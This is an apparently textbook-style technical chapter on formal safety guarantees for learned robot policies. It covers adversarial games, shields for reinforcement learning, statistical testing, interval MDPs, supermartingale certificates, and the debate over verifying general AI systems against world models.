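A robot with perfect sensors may still lack a full list of what can happen next. A synthesis tool that has such a list can search a game to the end before play begins. A learner has to find out what can happen by playing, so it may never see a move that its opponent holds back during training, and it may destroy itself while exploring.

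### Solving a game backwards

A robot sorts parcels in a workshop with two doors. In each turn, an opponent may close one open door, and then the robot does one of three things:

- *sort* parcels, which takes one turn
- *open* a closed door, which has no effect if both are open
- *lift* a heavy crate, which takes two turns because the robot must spend the next one setting it down

The robot is locked in once both doors are closed, and its goal is "always not locked in".

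A position records how many doors are closed, whether the robot is holding the crate, and whose turn it is. There are eight such positions, plus the one where the robot has failed. The solver works backwards from failure. It marks a position as losing if it is the opponent's turn and at least one move leads to a losing position, or if it is the robot's turn and every action leads to one.

| Round | New losing positions | Reason | Positions left |
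|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both doors closed | the robot has failed | 8 |
| 1 | one door closed, opponent to move (with or without the crate) | the opponent closes the other door | 6 |
| 2 | one door closed, robot to move, holding the crate | the robot can only set the crate down | 5 |
| 3 | no door closed, opponent to move, robot holding the crate | the opponent closes a door | 4 |
| 4 | none | | 4 |

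The four remaining positions form the winning region. To stay in it, the robot sorts while both doors are open, reopens a door as soon as the opponent closes it, and never lifts the crate. This policy keeps the robot safe against every opponent that follows the rules. It doesn't guarantee that any parcels get sorted, since the opponent can keep the robot reopening doors by closing one every turn.

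### A move the opponent never makes in training

Suppose a learner trains in this workshop against an opponent that only closes the left door. Over millions of games, the robot sorts parcels and lifts crates with the left door closed and is never locked in. A game built from these records has no losing positions, so every policy appears safe. The real opponent closes the left door, waits for the robot to sort or lift, and then closes the right one, locking the robot in.

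More training games would not have helped. In a second workshop, where the right door has no motor and can't close, the same training opponent produces exactly the same records however many games the robot plays. With the sticking door in an earlier section, identical records were only likely, and more samples made them less likely. A bound on p_min doesn't help either, because it applies only to chance outcomes and puts no limit on how rarely an opponent chooses a move.

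A cautious robot could reopen the left door every time and be safe in both workshops. But this requires someone to know that the right door might close, and it only works because one policy is safe in both cases. Suppose instead that the robot has to shelter in one of two side rooms, and the opponent can lock one of them but never did so in training. Whatever the robot does, it will choose the locked room with probability at least one half against one of the two possible opponents.

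An opponent can also make training useless by being too helpful. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* gives the example of an opponent that moves first and can send the learner straight to the learner's target. If the opponent does this in every training game, the learner always wins but learns nothing about the rest of the game. The paper concludes that learning against a truly adversarial opponent is impossible for reachability goals, and that both players must learn the game together.

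The worst-case guarantee is lost if the opponent may have unknown moves. If someone can supply a list of the opponent's possible moves, the guarantee holds only if that list is complete.

### Games that are too large to search

The workshop has only nine positions, but no search of the game built from the training records can find the missing move. The problem is different in games where the solver knows every move but has too many positions to examine.

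LTL synthesis has this second difficulty. The user divides the propositions of a formula into those that the environment sets and those that the controller sets. The environment may give its propositions any values at each step, so the tool considers every move the environment could make, except any that the formula wrongly rules out. Like a planner, the tool turns the formula into a deterministic automaton, but it then solves a game on that automaton. The problem is complete for doubly exponential time (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026, *SemML 2.0*). The function 2^(2^n) grows from about 4 billion at n = 5 to about 1.8 × 10^19 at n = 6.

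Synthesis takes less time for the fragment of LTL called generalized reactivity(1), or GR(1). Apart from rules about the start and about single steps, a GR(1) formula requires the controller to do certain things infinitely often if the environment does certain other things infinitely often. *Semantic Labelling and Learning for Parity Game Solving in LTL Synthesis* (2019) mentions a symbolic method for GR(1) that takes cubic time. But the time is cubic in the number of positions, and each extra proposition can double that number, so twenty propositions can give about a million positions.

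Machine learning can help with full LTL without weakening the guarantee. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025), in *SemML*, describe a tool that builds only part of the game. When it tries to prove that the controller wins, it repeats the following steps:

1. In each controller position, a learned model ranks the possible moves, and the tool explores the best one.
2. In each environment position, the tool explores every move.
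3. A conventional solver looks for a winning strategy in the explored part, counting unexplored positions as losses.
4. If the solver finds no strategy, the tool goes back and explores the next-best moves in some controller positions.

The tool also does this with the roles reversed, to look for a proof that the environment wins.

In the workshop, good advice would be to sort when both doors are open and to open a closed door. The tool would then need to explore only three of the nine positions to prove that the robot is safe. If the model recommended lifting the crate first, the tool would explore more positions, find that lifting loses, and return to the other actions. Bad advice slows the tool down but can't produce a false proof, because the tool never counts an unexplored position as a win for the controller. *Guessing Winning Policies in LTL Synthesis by Semantic Learning* (2023) makes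 the same point about Strix, another tool that builds games in parts, where a strategy that wins on the constructed part also wins the whole game.

The tool can skip some of the controller's moves, but it must consider every move the environment can make. The learner in the workshop, by contrast, tried all of its own actions but saw only some of the opponent's.

SemML 2.0 ran on the 1,585 benchmarks of the 2025 synthesis competition SYNTCOMP, with a limit of 30 minutes each.

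| Tool | Decided whether a controller exists | Produced the answer as a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,213 |

All the tools solved 924 of the benchmarks in under ten seconds, and none of them solved 128, so the differences between the tools come from a few hundred benchmarks. The learned models had trained only on synthetic formulas. SemML 2.0 gave no answer, rather than an unreliable one, on the 173 benchmarks it could not decide. Size therefore makes the guarantee harder to compute, and in practice sometimes impossible to obtain, but it doesn't make a completed answer less trustworthy.

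### Learning both sides in a simulator

To avoid relying on a particular training opponent, a learner can play both sides in a simulator. The usual model is a turn-based stochastic game, an MDP in which an opponent chooses the actions in some states. A common algorithm, minimax-Q, works like Q-learning but takes the lowest action value instead of the highest in states where the opponent moves. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* that minimax-Q can learn the correct worst-case values even from poor play, as long as every action in every state, including the opponent's states, is taken infinitely often.

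An opponent also makes it harder to give the learner rewards that match the goal. The limit-deterministic Büchi automata from the section on rewards make guesses, and an opponent can respond to them. Suppose the goal is "eventually always lit", and the opponent can switch the lamp off for one step, once in the whole run. Every run meets this goal, but the automaton accepts a run only if the robot announces a moment from which the lamp stays on. The opponent can wait for the announcement and then switch the lamp off. If the robot never makes an announcement, the automaton also rejects the run, so the reported value is 0 although the true value is 1. Random events don't cause this problem, because their probabilities don't depend on the robot's announcement.

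Methods for games therefore use deterministic automata. A deterministic parity automaton gives every transition a numeric priority and accepts a run if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is odd. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) turn this condition into a reachability goal by ending runs at random. With three priorities, a transition of priority 2 ends the run in failure with probability ε, one of priority 1 ends it in success with probability ε², and one of priority 0 ends it in failure with probability ε³. If ε is small enough, a run that stays in a loop usually ends on a transition with the loop's highest priority, which gives the correct outcome.

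How small ε must be depends on the game. Suppose a loop that should count as a failure has one transition of priority 2 and 99 of priority 1. With ε = 0.01, each lap ends in failure with probability about 0.01 and in success with probability about 0.0099, so the loop gets a value of about one half. With ε = 0.0001, the value is about 0.01. Hahn and colleagues prove that optimal strategies for small enough ε are also optimal for the original game. But as with λ in the earlier scheme, the threshold depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know.

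A small ε also makes episodes long. With six priorities and ε = 0.01, a run that visits only priority-0 states lasts 10^12 steps on average. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2021) object in *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* that the required episode length grows exponentially with the number of priorities. They instead use a separate reward and discount for each priority, introduced only when needed. Their 2020 method used Rabin automata, and for goals that need several Rabin pairs it gave only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

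PAC guarantees also exist, but they require extra knowledge. *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wen and Topcu, 2016) presents a method for learning a strategy that meets an LTL goal with probability 1 and earns a near-optimal discounted reward. According to Bozkurt and colleagues (2020), the method assumes that the user knows the graph and that some strategy meets the goal with probability 1. The learner can then compute the winning region before it starts sampling, as a planner would, so the samples are mainly needed to find high rewards within that region.

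| Method | What the user must supply | Goals | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and Topcu | the graph, and a goal the robot can meet with probability 1 | those with a deterministic Büchi automaton | PAC |
| Hahn and colleagues | a small enough ε | all LTL | asymptotic |
| Bozkurt and colleagues, 2021 | discounts close enough to 1 | all LTL | asymptotic |
| *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* | a bound on the distance to the target | reachability | PAC |

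In the last of these, each player runs its own learning algorithm without seeing the other's states or actions, so no single learner has to control both sides. But both players must still follow their algorithms during training, which a real adversary has no reason to do.

### When the real opponent differs from the training opponent

A strategy with a worst-case value of 0.8 succeeds with probability at least 0.8 against every opponent whose moves are all in the simulator. This holds even if the opponent is stronger than the one in training, has a longer memory, or knows the robot's strategy in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover moves that the simulator leaves out, so whoever writes the simulator has to list the opponent's possible moves, just as they would for a synthesis tool.

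A strategy trained against one fixed opponent has a much weaker guarantee. In an example from Bozkurt and colleagues' 2021 paper, a robot has to "eventually always be charging". From the entrance, the action *go down* leads to the charger sooner or later. *Go up* also leads to a charger, where the robot gets stuck with probability 0.1. The opponent can move the robot away from the charger unless the robot is stuck.

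| Opponent | *go down* | *go up* |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the robot at the charger | 1 | 1 |
| moves the robot away whenever it can | 0 | 0.1 |

Against the first opponent, a learner has no reason to prefer either action, so it may settle on *go down*, which is worthless against the second. A learner that plays both sides chooses *go up*, because getting stuck is its only chance of success in the worst case. If the real opponent could also tow away a stuck robot, and the simulator left this out, the guarantee of 0.1 would be false.

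Playing for the worst case can also hurt performance when the opponent is mild. In the workshop, a robot that has to guard against both doors closing will never lift a crate, even if the real opponent never touches the right door.

### Exploration that the robot cannot undo

A planner can see that the action *fast* is dangerous by reading a row in a table, but a learner without a simulator has to take the action to find out, and it may not survive the result.

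Suppose a robot must leave a flooding room through a hatch on the left or the right. In building A, the left hatch leads to the hall and the right hatch drops the robot into the stairwell. In building B, the hatches are reversed. If the robot cannot tell which building it is in and goes left with probability q, the fall destroys it with probability 1 − q in A and q in B. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one building the robot is destroyed with probability one half or more.

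Unlike the sticking-door problem, this problem has no rare events. Here p_min is 1 and every run ends after one step, but knowing both facts would not make the learner any safer. Only knowledge that distinguishes the two buildings, such as the graph, would help.

If the robot can reset after a crash, it can try the left hatch once, see which building it is in, and choose correctly from then on, so it crashes at most once. Without resets, the danger grows with the number of rooms. If ten such rooms follow one another, there are 1,024 possible buildings. As long as the robot survives, it sees the same things in all of them, so its survival probabilities in the 1,024 buildings add up to 1. In at least one building, its chance of survival is therefore at most 1 in 1,024.

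Many of the published guarantees assume that someone can restart the run.

| Result | Restarts it relies on |
|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, impossibility for safety goals | to the initial state |
| Palasamudram and colleagues, guesses at p_min in stages | to the initial state, for each simulation |
| Fu and Topcu, PAC learning with a mixing time | sometimes to a random state |
| Voloshin and colleagues, LTL with p_min | to any state |
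| *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* | to a random initial state, by whichever player is to move |
| Q-learning and minimax-Q | whatever it takes to try every action infinitely often |

The last row covers Hahn and colleagues, Bozkurt and colleagues, and Chang and Bansal. If the robot can fall into a stairwell, trying every action infinitely often means falling infinitely often, so something has to bring the robot back each time.

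Alur and colleagues allow resets but say they believe their results also hold without them. This is plausible for impossibility results, since a learner without resets has fewer options. But the definition of a good policy would have to change, because theirs measures the satisfaction probability from the initial state, and the robot may be unable to return there. If the definition used the robot's current state instead, a PAC guarantee would not keep the robot out of the stairwell, because once it was there, no policy could do better and its own would count as optimal.

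Training can do harm even when the learner can be reset, because a PAC guarantee limits the number of samples or bad policies but doesn't limit the number of crashes. For a real robot, the guarantee holds only if resets are practical or if something prevents fatal actions before the robot tries them.

### How a shield works

A shield is a component that blocks actions which a model says could violate a safety goal. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). For the workshop, it works as follows:

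1. An engineer writes down the safety goal and a model of everything that affects it: the doors, the crate and the opponent's moves.
2. A solver computes the winning region.
3. For each winning position where the robot moves, the solver lists the actions that keep the game in the region.
4. During training and afterwards, the shield either shows the learner this list before it chooses or replaces a forbidden choice with an action from the list.

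| Position on the robot's turn | *sort* | *open* | *lift* |
|---|---|---|---|
| both doors open | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| one door closed | blocked | allowed | blocked |

The learner can explore freely within these limits, and it doesn't need a model of the parcels or the rewards. Building a shield therefore takes less work than planning the whole task, but the safety part of the model must still be complete.

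If the right door can't close in the model, the solver finds no losing positions, and the shield allows the robot to sort and lift with the left door closed. The guarantee then fails as it does for the unshielded learner. The opposite error is safe but can make the shield useless. If the opponent can close both doors in one turn in the model, every position in the workshop is losing when the opponent is to move. Every action leads to such a position, so the shield blocks them all.

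### Shields that allow some risk

In the original building with the stairwell, a strict shield would keep the robot in the bay forever, because every action on the landing can end in a fall. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed probabilistic shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). These shields also use the transition probabilities, and block an action only if it is too risky. One measure of an action's risk is the lowest probability of ever falling that the robot can still achieve after taking it.

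| Place | Action | Lowest risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| bay | *wait* | 0 |
| bay | *go* | 0.1 |
| landing | *slow* | 0.1 |
| landing | *fast* | 0.3 |
| hall | *deliver* | 0 |
| hall | *return* | 0.1 |

With a limit of 0.15 on the risk of each action, the shield blocks only *fast*. The total risk can still exceed 0.15, because a robot that keeps crossing the landing and returning takes only permitted actions but eventually falls with probability 1.

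One remedy is to make the remaining risk budget part of the state. Suppose the robot arrives on the landing with a budget of 0.2 and chooses *slow*. The immediate fall uses 0.1. The rest pays for the case in which the robot rolls back to the bay, where it again gets a budget of 0.2, while in the hall it gets none:

0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2.

When no budget is left in the hall, the shield blocks *return* but still allows *deliver*, so the robot can follow the best policy from the planning example, whose total risk is exactly 0.2.

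*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an agent training with its shield stays within a chosen risk threshold and can still earn a near-optimal reward. The proof requires the safety dynamics to be known, including their probabilities. The shield has more states and actions than the original MDP, which may slow learning.

### When the shield's model is learned

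Several results from 2026 relax this requirement. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes the graph is known and estimates the probabilities while the agent explores. The shield may be strict at first and becomes more permissive as the estimates improve.

It is hard to learn about a dangerous action in this way. Suppose the shield allows *slow* only once it is 99 per cent confident that the probability of an immediate fall is at most 0.2. The true value is 0.1, so the margin of error must shrink to about 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 265 tries, in which the robot would fall about 26 times. But the shield blocks the action until it has this evidence, so the samples have to come from a simulator, from old records or from a period with a looser limit. The paper describes balancing exploration and safety as one of the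 main challenges.

Using the observed frequency without a margin avoids the wait but is unsafe. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and an action has a true fall probability of 0.1. After 20 tries, the observed frequency is 0.05 or less with probability 0.39, so the shield often allows an action twice as risky as the limit permits. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier shields based on such point estimates can violate safety. Its method learns a set of models that contains the true MDP with high confidence, and allows only policies that are safe for every model in the set. The safety guarantee holds with high confidence during and after learning, and the shield becomes less restrictive as the set shrinks.

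But intervals alone aren't enough for an infinite horizon. No matter how many safe deliveries the learner sees, the interval still includes a small probability of falling, so under the shield's worst-case assumption, a robot that delivers forever will eventually fall. As with learned policies, the remedy is extra knowledge, such as a graph in which *deliver* can't lead to the stairwell.

Another approach avoids a complete model by looking only a few steps ahead. In the workshop, a shield that checks only the next turn would allow *lift* while both doors are open, because the opponent needs two turns to lock the robot in. By the time the shield detects the danger, the robot is holding the crate and can't open a door. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) address this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* by judging whole options, which are actions that last several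 steps, such as lifting the crate and setting it down. They train a second learner, called a critic, to estimate the probability that an option will finish safely.

In their navigation tests in a simulated city, training was considerably safer than with one-step shields, and task performance was about the same. But the critic learns its estimates from training runs, so it can miss dangers that never occurred in them. If the right door never closed in training, the critic would rate lifting the crate as safe.

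### Shields when the state is partly hidden

So far, we have assumed that the shield can observe which position the robot is in. If the robot can't detect whether the left door is closed, the shield must track both possibilities and allow only actions that are safe in both. In the workshop this leaves only *open*, so the robot stays safe but never sorts a parcel.

This caution also requires more computation. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) compares visible and hidden states in models whose probabilities are uncertain. Deciding whether an agent can stay safe with certainty takes linear time when the agent sees the state, but is EXPTIME-complete when it doesn't. Whether it can stay safe with at least a given probability is undecidable when the state is hidden.

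*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) addresses safety that must hold with certainty. Its method tracks the possible states with a partial model that over-approximates the transition graph by including every real transition and perhaps some that can't occur. The extra transitions make the shield stricter but not unsafe. Because the number of sets of possible states grows exponentially, the method divides the shield into connected sub-shields, each covering sets of limited size.

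If some risk is acceptable, the shield can use probabilities. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) assumes known dynamics and starts from a shield designed for an agent that sees the true state. It then computes the probability that this shield would allow each action, given everything the agent has observed. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that both doors are open, the probability that *sort* is allowed is 0.95, so a threshold of 0.9 would allow it. If the robot did this 20 times with independent errors, it would sort with a door closed at least once with probability 0.64.

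*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of a mathematical model of the camera. Conformal prediction calibrates a detector on labelled examples so that it outputs a set containing the true state with a chosen probability. The shield uses this set to restrict the agent's actions. In a case study of a taxiing aircraft, this improved safety, but the aircraft sometimes reached states where the shield allowed no action. For instance, if the set includes both the left and right edges of the taxiway, every steering action may be unsafe at one of them.

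The paper adds that shielded agents can get stuck even with perfect perception. This can't happen with the strict shield in the workshop, because the solver keeps a position only if some action stays in the winning region. Shields with imperfect perception don't have that property in general. The conformal shield's guarantee also covers only a limited number of steps, and the paper leaves a proof of safety over the whole run to future work.

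## Checking a learned policy before relying on it

Even if training gave no guarantee, an operator can freeze the finished policy and examine it. This is easier than learning, because the operator has only one policy to judge and doesn't have to show that it is the best. The operator can test the policy just by running it, but proving something about every future step also requires a model of the environment.

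### Testing with sampled runs

Each test run either meets the goal or fails, so testing amounts to estimating the bias of a coin. Setting the earlier Hoeffding margin to ε and solving for the number of independent runs, k, gives

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval instead. It uses exact binomial probabilities to rule out success rates that would make the observed count too unlikely. For the same accuracy and confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs.

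After 300 runs without a failure, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the policy's failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This is because a policy with failure rate f passes 300 runs in a row with probability (1 − f)^300, which is below 5 per cent once f exceeds 0.00994. After n runs without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, so bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million such runs.

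Some common methods give false confidence, such as the textbook interval for a proportion. Its margin is proportional to √(r(1 − r)/k), where r is the observed success rate and k is the number of trials. If all 300 of 300 trials succeed, r is 1 and the margin is 0, so the interval includes only a success rate of 100 per cent. A policy with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce this result 74 per cent of the time.

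A similar problem arises when a tester recomputes the interval after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough, because the tester is more likely to stop after a lucky streak. Even Clopper–Pearson intervals can then miss the true value more often than their stated error rate. In Budde and colleagues' survey of existing tools, only 2 of the 10 that let users set the accuracy in advance estimated probabilities soundly by default. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs before testing starts.

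Using test results to choose between policies can also make those results misleading. Suppose an operator tests 20 saved versions of a policy with 300 runs each, and every version has a failure rate of 1 per cent. Each version has only a 4.9 per cent chance of passing all its runs, but if the versions' results are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one version will. The operator therefore needs to test the best-performing version again on fresh runs.

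### What testing cannot show

A policy that fails with probability one in 100,000 at each step passes 99 per cent of 1,000-step tests, although its probability of satisfying "always safe" is 0. The test result is correct but applies only to 1,000-step runs.

Longer use requires more evidence. Suppose the robot will take 10 million steps in its lifetime and should have a 95 per cent chance of never falling. The risk per step must then be at most about 5 in a billion. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is this low takes about 580 million steps without a fall, assuming the risk is the same at every step. A part that wears out after 5 million steps would violate this assumption, and a million separate tests of 580 steps each would not reveal it.

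For "eventually depot", a tester can count runs that haven't arrived by the end of the test as failures. This can only make the policy look worse, so the lower end of the interval remains valid. For "always not stairwell", counting runs that haven't entered the stairwell by the end of the test as successes can only make the policy look better, so the upper end remains valid but the lower end may not.

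The tests must also match the conditions in which the robot will work. If the opponent in the workshop never closes the right door during testing, more tests will not reveal that it can. The tester also needs to check the robot's true position, since a faulty detector can report success in every run.

### From samples to an interval MDP

An operator who wants to cover all future steps can use the runs to learn a model, such as an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses such models to find a policy with the best worst-case performance. The same calculation can check a frozen policy.

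Suppose the robot has tried *slow* 1,000 times and rolled back to the bay 500 times, reached the hall 400 times and fallen 100 times. The operator again divides the allowed error among the unknown transitions, as Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) do in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. The original building has seven transitions with unknown probabilities. For a total error of 0.05, each gets about 0.007, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.053:

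| Result of *slow* | Observed frequency | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| bay | 0.5 | 0.447 to 0.553 |
| hall | 0.4 | 0.347 to 0.453 |
| stairwell | 0.1 | 0.047 to 0.153 |

The formula that Suilen and colleagues print for these intervals divides the margin by the number of transitions, when it should divide the error rate. In this example, that would shrink the margin from 0.043 to 0.006, and the interval for the bay would contain the true value only about 30 per cent of the time.

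To find the worst case, the solver sets each probability to the lower end of its interval, which leaves 0.159 to distribute. It gives as much of this as possible to the worst next state, the stairwell, raising its probability to 0.153. The rest goes to the next worst, the bay, raising it to 0.5. The hall stays at 0.347. A robot that keeps trying *slow* then reaches the hall with probability 0.347/(0.347 + 0.153), or about 0.69. In a larger model, the solver repeats this for every state in each round of value iteration, because the ranking of next states can change as their values change. Latha and colleagues prove that for a broad class of such models, finding the worst case is equivalent to solving a game in which an opponent picks the probabilities after each action.

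The best worst-case policy depends on the amount of data. The following values assume that the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities:

| Tries of each action | Worst case for *slow* | Worst case for *fast* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.53 | *fast* |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.65 | *slow* |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.68 | *slow* |

With 100 tries, the solver picks *fast*, although *slow* is better in the real building. The guarantee of 0.53 still holds, because the true success rate of *fast* is 0.7.

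Several methods get tighter intervals from the same data. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reports that better statistics and use of the model's structure reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 100. For rare events, the choice of interval alone makes a large difference. If a transition never occurs in 10,000 tries, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.017 on its probability in this example, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0.0006.

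The operator can also pool data from two corridors if the same worn tyre causes slips in both. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, extend this to probabilities that are known functions of shared parameters, and report substantially tighter estimates than with separate intervals. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses the structure of models whose transitions split into smaller parts, and gives a worst-case bound after any number of interactions.

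### The transition that nobody listed

These refinements all reduce the data needed, but most of the methods still require the operator to know which transitions are possible. Suilen and colleagues state this as their first assumption. Each listed transition gets a probability interval above zero, and any unlisted transition has probability exactly zero.

Suppose the operator's list leaves out the one-in-a-million fall during *deliver*. The solver then treats the hall and the depot as a safe loop and reports that the robot meets its full goal with probability at least 0.69, when the true probability is 0. More samples would narrow the intervals around the wrong model and raise the reported figure towards 0.8. The operator can't tell from the data that the list is incomplete until a run includes the fall.

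Listing every conceivable fall causes the opposite problem, which also occurs with learned shields. The interval for the probability of a fall during *deliver* always extends above zero, so the guaranteed probability of meeting the full goal is 0 even if the hall is safe.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies probability intervals that run from zero to a positive number, so a transition may or may not exist. Verification then becomes similar to solving a game, and it requires automata whose guesses don't depend on knowing the future, for the same reason as in the lamp example with an opponent. The operator can use the method without knowing whether a transition exists, but the method can't turn that uncertainty into a proof that the hall is safe.

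An operator who doesn't know the graph can also infer it from samples, given a lower bound on p_min, with the drawback described earlier. Recent work still needs either the graph or such a bound. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), which covers games where players move at the same time, takes the true set of possible transitions as an input to its algorithm.

### Policies for changing conditions

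An interval MDP describes a single environment, but a drone may face different winds each day. Schnitzer and colleagues (2024) treat each day's conditions as a separate MDP drawn from an unknown distribution. For most of their benchmarks, they draw 600 such environments and use half to train a policy. In each of the other 300, they learn an interval MDP from up to a million runs and compute a lower bound on the policy's performance. They use the lowest of these 300 bounds as the policy's performance guarantee.

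On the drone benchmark, the guaranteed success rate was 0.7100, and the policy's true success rate in the worst of the environments was 0.7110. With 99 per cent confidence, the risk that the policy's success rate would fall below 0.7100 in a new environment was at most 2.7 per cent. The measured risk was 0.3 per cent.

The reasoning is similar to that for the test with 300 successful runs, except that each trial is now an entire environment. If the success rates in the 300 environments were known exactly, the bound on the risk would be about 1.5 per cent. The higher figure allows for some of the lower bounds being wrong.

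Schnitzer and colleagues compute the intervals using the Wilson score with continuity correction. Budde and colleagues list this method as unsound because its actual confidence can fall below the stated level, especially when that level is high or the probability being estimated is near 0 or 1. Schnitzer and colleagues need very high confidence in each interval because they allow an error probability of only one in 10,000 per environment and divide it among many transitions. Clopper–Pearson intervals would remove this doubt. The guarantee also assumes that future conditions come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it would not cover winter storms for a drone tested in summer.

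### Certificates for neural policies

Interval MDPs need a finite list of states, but a neural policy usually acts on continuous ones. A supermartingale certificate can cover all of its future steps without such a list. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. To certify safety, the operator looks for a function V of the state that has three properties:

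- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected next value of V under the policy is no higher than its current value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of V. Suppose V starts at 0.1 and the robot has a 20 per cent chance of eventually falling. If we stop each run when the robot falls, the average of V would have to reach at least 0.2, which is impossible if V never rises on average.

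For example, suppose a neural network steers a robot towards a charger at the centre of a round platform with a radius of 10 metres. The robot starts 1 metre from the charger. Each step halves the robot's distance x from the charger with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the wheels slip and x grows by half.

The function V = x/10 equals 1 at the edge. Its expected next value is (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5) · V, or 0.6 V, so it is a valid certificate and proves that the risk of ever falling is at most 0.1. Higher powers of x/10 can prove much more:

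| Function V | Expected growth per step, 10 per cent slips | Expected growth per step, 25 per cent slips | Risk it would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| (x/10)³ | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| (x/10)⁵ | 0.79 | 1.92 | 0.00001 |

If the growth factor is above 1, V rises on average and gives no bound on the risk. The fifth power gives the best bound if the wheels slip 10 per cent of the time, but that bound is invalid if they slip 25 per cent of the time. An operator who knows only that the wheels slip at most 25 per cent of the time can use the third power to prove that the risk is at most 0.001. The proof therefore allows some uncertainty about the dynamics, but the operator has to supply the limits.

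For most real systems, nobody can find V by hand. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train a second neural network to represent it. A verifier checks the conditions at the points of a grid, with a margin that covers the states in between. If it finds a violation, it adds that point to the training data and the networks are retrained. The guarantee holds only once every grid point passes, so poor training can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one.

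Computing the expected next value of V requires knowing the dynamics and the noise distribution. The verifier's grid also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the verifier never finds a certificate, the policy may still be safe.

### A world model for general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to general AI systems. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

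In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a complete enough model of the physical world to draw strong conclusions from them. Even a verifier that can check every step of a proof can't check that the model includes everything that might go wrong. The unlisted fall is a much smaller example of the same problem.

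Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be complete. It can include wide margins for unknowns, experts can examine it, and a monitor can switch to a safe backup controller when observations stop matching the model's predictions. These measures help most when a mismatch appears before any serious damage. A monitor would detect the one-in-a-million fall only once the robot was falling, and margins wide enough to cover every such accident might leave the robot unable to do anything useful.

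As of 2026, the proposal is still a research programme. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on it since 2024 under the name Safeguarded AI. Published proofs of this kind cover narrow systems with well-understood dynamics, and none is known for a general-purpose AI system acting in the open world.

### Questions to ask about a guarantee

The same few questions apply to almost any guarantee claimed for a learned policy. The answers here are for the 2026 claim by Palasamudram and colleagues that, with probability 1, their staged algorithm outputs only optimal policies after some finite stage.

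1. *Which goal does it cover, and over how many steps?* The theorem covers reaching a labelled target, with no deadline. The paper adds that any such algorithm immediately gives one for all LTL goals. That is too quick, because turning an LTL goal into a labelled target depends on the unknown model.

2. *Does it apply to the policy that will be used?* The operator can't tell, because the stage after which it applies is unknown.

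3. *What does the user have to supply?* The user supplies a finite list of states and actions, correct labels for the target and a simulator that can restart from the initial state. The algorithm does not need p_min or the graph.

4. *Would a wrong assumption show up in the data?* Not necessarily. If an early guess for p_min is too high, the error may stay hidden until a later stage corrects it.

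5. *Does the theorem cover the program that produced the results?* It does not. Besides running too few simulations for the proof, the program stops once another stage no longer narrows the bounds by more than a chosen threshold, while the theorem is about a learner that never stops.

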